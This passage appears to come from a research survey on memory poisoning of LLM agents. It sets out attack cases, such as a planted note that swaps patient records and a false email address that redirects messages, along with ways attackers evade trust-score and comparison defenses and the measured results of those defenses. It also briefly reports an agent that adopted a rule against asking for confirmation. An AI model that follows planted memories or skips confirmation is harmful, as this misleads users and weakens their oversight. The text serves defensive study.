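| When the agent writes the lesson | The source and the surrounding text | How the lesson will affect later tasks |
| When the harness retrieves it | The current task and the other lessons retrieved | Poison that agrees with those lessons |
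| When it would change an action | The exact action, recipient or amount | Wrong answers and skipped steps |

### Trust scores for hospital records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. All staff share the agent's memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, adds a note while asking normal questions, claiming that patient A's data has moved to patient B's number. If the attack works, the agent later answers a colleague's question about A with B's data.

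The experimenters tried 50 wordings of the note, with one pair of patients and one final question. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's number.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six ordinary records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six ordinary records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six ordinary records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

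With GPT-4o-mini, the ordinary records mostly kept the planted notes out of the top three. With Llama, the planted notes reached the top three about as often as before, but the agent followed the correct examples instead. Retrieving more records let more of the planted notes take effect.

Two of the six ordinary records concerned the same patient as the final question, so they competed strongly for retrieval. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about a real hospital, but the effect is in the same direction as in MemoryDojo, where ordinary history also made agents retrieve planted instructions less often.

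Sunil and colleagues then built a defense that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1.

1. A guard model judges whether the agent's code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether the answer is right.
2. Further checks adjust the score. They compare the answer with the known correct one, can rerun the code in isolation, and look for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another.
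3. The agent stores the memory only if the score is high enough.
4. At retrieval, the score falls with the memory's age. The harness leaves out memories below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

They ran 101 poisoned queries against this defense twice, with a different model each time serving as both agent and guard.

| Model | Candidates | Stored | Poisoned entries among those stored |
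|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 151 | 82 | 54 |

The defense was too strict with GPT-4o-mini. It kept out the poison but also rejected harmless entries, so the agent learned nothing. With Gemini, it was too lax, and about two-thirds of what the agent stored was poison.

Both runs used the default settings, and the difference between them came from the judging model. Gemini gave all 82 stored entries a score of 1.0 and every rejected entry 0.4 or less, so any threshold between those values would have let in the same 54 poisoned entries. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, but a threshold can separate good lessons from bad ones only if the judge scores them differently.

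Lowering scores with age doesn't solve this, because a useful lesson fades as fast as a planted one of the same age. In a simulation of retrieval at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of the 82 entries.

Pan and colleagues tested the same defense on DeepSeek-V4-Flash against five ways of manipulating how an agent forms memories. The average attack success rate barely fell, from 58.8% to 58.5%. Many of those attacks used authentic records, which contain no suspicious phrases for the defense to find.

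### Scoring the source as well as the content

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies attacks that arrive through an office assistant's email and calendar. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address, and when the user later writes to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four models, about 98% of attacks entered memory, and they changed the agent's behavior about 60% of the time.

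Their defense, AM-Sentry, offers three policies for writing memories. In the simplest, a model decides whether a memory would be useful. In the middle policy, the model scores the memory's future usefulness *u*, its reliability *r*, its type *t* and its origin *o*. Ordinary code then calculates

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*,

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*).

The agent stores the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for instructions and 0 for facts. The origin score ranges from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user, and email from an untrusted outsider scores 0.2. The table applies the second formula to three memories from such an outsider.

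| Memory | Type | Vulnerability | Passes this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 1.0 | 0.80 | No |
| A workflow | 0.7 | 0.56 | Yes |
| New contact details | 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes |

A false address can therefore pass, because its usefulness is still 0.6 even if the model rates it essential but completely unreliable. The formula guards against commands from strangers, but their false facts can do just as much damage. This may be why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

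The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects any memory that seems likely to redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorized actions. For the remaining memories, it combines scores for sensitivity, source, contradiction, instructions, verifiability and future use. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first model. This policy lowered the average admission rate for attacks to 15% across three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%.

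AM-Sentry can also use a model to screen memories at retrieval and drop any that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, contain instructions from an untrusted source, or rest on an outsider's unverifiable claims. With this screen and the strictest policy, the average attack success rate fell below 12% for three models and to about 20% for Llama.

The loss of usefulness was small. On questions and tasks from a simulated working week, an agent using A-MEM gave answers that matched the reference less well, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models with the strictest policy or the screen. The agent chose tools about as accurately as before. With Llama, answers got steadily worse as the policies became stricter, because Llama also blocked legitimate memories.

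These results are the best evidence here that scoring sources can help without unacceptable drawbacks. However, Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and wrote the working week themselves, and their attackers didn't know about the defense. An attacker who knew about it could present an instruction as a fact or a workflow. Another defense, a prompt that asked a GPT model to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as descriptions or polite requests.

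### Testing a lesson on trusted tasks

Another way to check a new lesson is to measure what it does to performance. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that an attacker who controls 1% of a filter's training messages can make the filter useless. One of their defenses, reject on negative impact, tests each message before the filter learns from it. Let *T* be the existing training set and *Q* a set of messages whose labels people have confirmed. The impact of a new message *x* is

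impact(*x*) = accuracy on *Q* after training on *T* and *x* − accuracy on *Q* after training on *T*.

The filter rejects *x* if the impact is too negative. For instance, if the filter labels 92 of 100 trusted messages correctly without *x* and 85 with it, the impact is −7 points.

An agent could test lessons in the same way, using tasks with known outcomes. The attacker doesn't control these tasks, so planted lessons can't be used to validate each other, as they can in the neighbour tests used in case-based reasoning. But the agent has to test lessons one at a time, adding each accepted lesson to the store before testing the next. Suppose the three highest-ranked lessons decide an answer by vote, all three are correct, and an attacker submits two false lessons that rank above them. Either false lesson alone would replace one correct lesson and lose the vote 2 to 1, so its impact would be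 zero. If the agent tested both separately against the original store, it would accept both, and together they would outvote the remaining correct lesson.

Nelson and colleagues found that the defense stops some attacks. A message aimed at one particular future email can get past it, because the trusted set may contain nothing similar to that email. A planted lesson about a rare bug would pass for the same reason. An instruction to send an extra email would also pass, unless the test checks for unwanted actions too.

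Testing lessons is also far more expensive than testing email. At AdaRepair-Mem's average of $1.52 per bug, testing one lesson on 100 trusted bugs costs about $152. Chance could still hide a small effect with 100 bugs, as in Renor's experiment.

### Comparing memories with one another

An agent without trusted tasks can compare the memories it retrieves with one another. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason about the task separately with each memory. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and the relations between them, and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. It stores the rejected chains separately. If the agent's next plan resembles one of them, the agent has to revise the plan.

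Wei and colleagues used AgentPoison, an attack that writes directly to memory, to test it on a health-records agent. DPR and REALM are two retrieval methods.

| Model and retrieval | Attack success, no defense | With A-MemGuard | Accuracy on harmless tasks, no defense | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
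| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

The reduction of over 95% claimed in the abstract fits the retrieval stage, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The table's figures are for completed attacks, and in two of the four setups more than a third of attacks still succeeded. The defense also lowered accuracy by about ten points in two setups. Against an attacker who could only send queries, it reduced the attack success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

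Retrieving more memories helped this defense. With Llama and DPR, attack success fell from 42% with two memories to 4% with eight. In Sunil and colleagues' experiment, retrieving more had made the attack stronger. The results probably differ because A-MemGuard compares the memories before the agent uses them, so extra harmless ones strengthen the majority. Without that comparison, retrieving more memories gives the agent more chances to pick up a poisoned one.

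The method assumes that most of the retrieved memories are harmless. Karamchandani and colleagues defeated it by planting entries that cited one another until they formed the majority. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that coordinated planting is visible in metadata, so source records could help where comparing content fails. Comparison can also reject a lesson about a rare exception, such as one about leap years retrieved among several about time zones.

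In the test by Pan and colleagues, A-MemGuard lowered average attack success from 58.8% to 50.6%. Most of the reduction came from attacks that changed the order in which the agent merged its records, where success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. When the attacker instead controlled which authentic records the agent kept, and so could keep ones that agreed with each other, success rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%.

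### A guarantee from voting

With labels in place of written lessons, a majority vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove it for voting among the *k* nearest neighbours. Let *a* be the winning label with *s*ₐ votes and *b* the runner-up with *s*_b. The result stays the same as long as the attacker adds, changes or removes at most

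⌈(*s*ₐ − *s*_b + *tie*) / 2⌉ − 1

examples. The brackets mean rounding up, and *tie* is 1 if the program settles ties in favor of *a* and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by two because a planted example that gets among the *k* nearest pushes another one out. At worst, *a* loses a vote and *b* gains one, which shrinks the lead by two.

Suppose that of the 11 stored failures nearest to a new date failure, nine are labeled "wrong time zone" and two are labeled "leap-year bug". The lead is seven, so "wrong time zone" still wins the vote with up to ⌈7/2⌉ − 1 = 3 planted examples.

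| Planted examples | Wrong time zone | Leap-year bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

With three neighbours, a unanimous vote withstands one planted example, and a vote of 2 to 1 withstands none. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in most of their experiments on images. They found that using fewer neighbours gives better accuracy without an attack, but accuracy falls faster as the number of poisoned examples grows.

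The guarantee doesn't cover written lessons, because a lesson in a prompt has no fixed share of the vote. The model reads all the lessons together, and one of them may cause it to disregard the others. A planted lesson can also add an action, such as copying a stranger into an email, without changing the answer that the others support. And agents often retrieve only a few past records, which would leave little margin even if each counted as a vote.

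An agent could recover part of the guarantee by answering once per lesson, using only that lesson, and then taking a vote. This is an inference from the theorem, and it requires a fixed list of possible answers and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If five lessons all led to the same answer, two planted lessons couldn't change the result. But the agent would need five model calls and couldn't use lessons that only work together.

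The formula also assumes a limit on how many examples an attacker can plant. An attacker who can add as many as they like will exceed any margin. Counting at most one vote per source would enforce a limit, but only if the attacker can't easily create new sources.

### Information without authority

All these checks miss some poisoned lessons, so a further proposed safeguard is to limit how the agent uses a lesson after reading it. The agent may consider a stored lesson when deciding how to act, but may never treat it as authorization to act.

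Torres and colleagues' retrieval screen includes the rule that "memories are data, not commands", although it keeps instructions from trusted sources. Dash and colleagues recommend judging memories by what the agent has permission to store, do and contact. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PerMIT, a system in which each confirmation covers one exact value and one tool.

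In a strict version, the user or operator keeps a list of permissions *P* outside the agent's memory. For a request *q*, the harness allows only the actions in

*A*(*P*, *q*).

The memory store *M* doesn't appear in this formula. Lessons can influence which allowed action the agent chooses, but they can't add actions to the allowed set. If a planted email has changed a colleague's stored address, the agent can propose sending to the new address, but the harness asks the user to confirm it before sending anything. This confirmation works even if every earlier check missed the false address.

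It doesn't protect against wrong answers or omissions. The hospital agent has permission to read both patients' records, so it can still report the wrong patient's stay. Karamchandani and colleagues planted records stating that the agent had already validated some data, which led it to skip the validation. To stop this, the harness has to require a fresh result from the validation itself and not accept a memory as proof.

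One objection is that this rule would also block useful lessons. Many good lessons are instructions, such as to write a small test before a fix. Users want an agent to remember that it needn't ask before running the tests. If it has to ask again in every session, its memory saves them little effort.

The rule allows advice about things the agent may already do, which includes most lessons about how to work. The user can also give lasting permission to run the tests, as long as the harness records it as a permission with a clear scope. Such a record would have helped in the case Liang and colleagues studied, where an agent turned one remark during a cleanup into a general rule against asking for confirmation.

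This reply is convincing for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, where confirming takes seconds and a mistake may be permanent. It is weaker for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day, because users who are asked to confirm every change will probably start approving without reading. Such an agent therefore needs broad permissions for actions that are easy to undo, and a planted lesson can still do harm within those permissions.

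### What human review costs

A person could also review lessons before the agent uses them, but there is little published evidence on how much effort this takes in a working system. Pan and colleagues had two people inspect all 1,016 cases in their benchmark, and the inspectors sent 48 back for correction. A research project can therefore carefully review about a thousand items, but an agent keeps producing new lessons.

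The hospital agent that Xiong and colleagues studied added 2,311 records when it stored everything. Reviewing them would take about 77 hours, assuming two minutes per record. Reviewing the 912 records that passed the strict check would take about 30 hours.

Reading lessons may not be enough to catch the bad ones. For example, a reviewer can't tell from an email whether a colleague's address has really changed, and has to call the colleague to check. A reviewer who reads lessons one at a time can also miss harm that comes from several lessons combined, or from what an attacker left out.

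Reviewers can save time by starting where a mistake would matter most. Leake and Whitehead's expert did far better by starting with the longest chains of adaptations than by checking at random. An agent's reviewer could start with lessons that come from outsiders or that affect payments, permissions or safety checks.

Waiting to review a lesson until it would first affect such an action should save more time. Xiong and colleagues' agents rarely used most of the records they stored, so many lessons might never need review. The reviewer would also see the proposed action, such as the address the agent is about to send a contract to.
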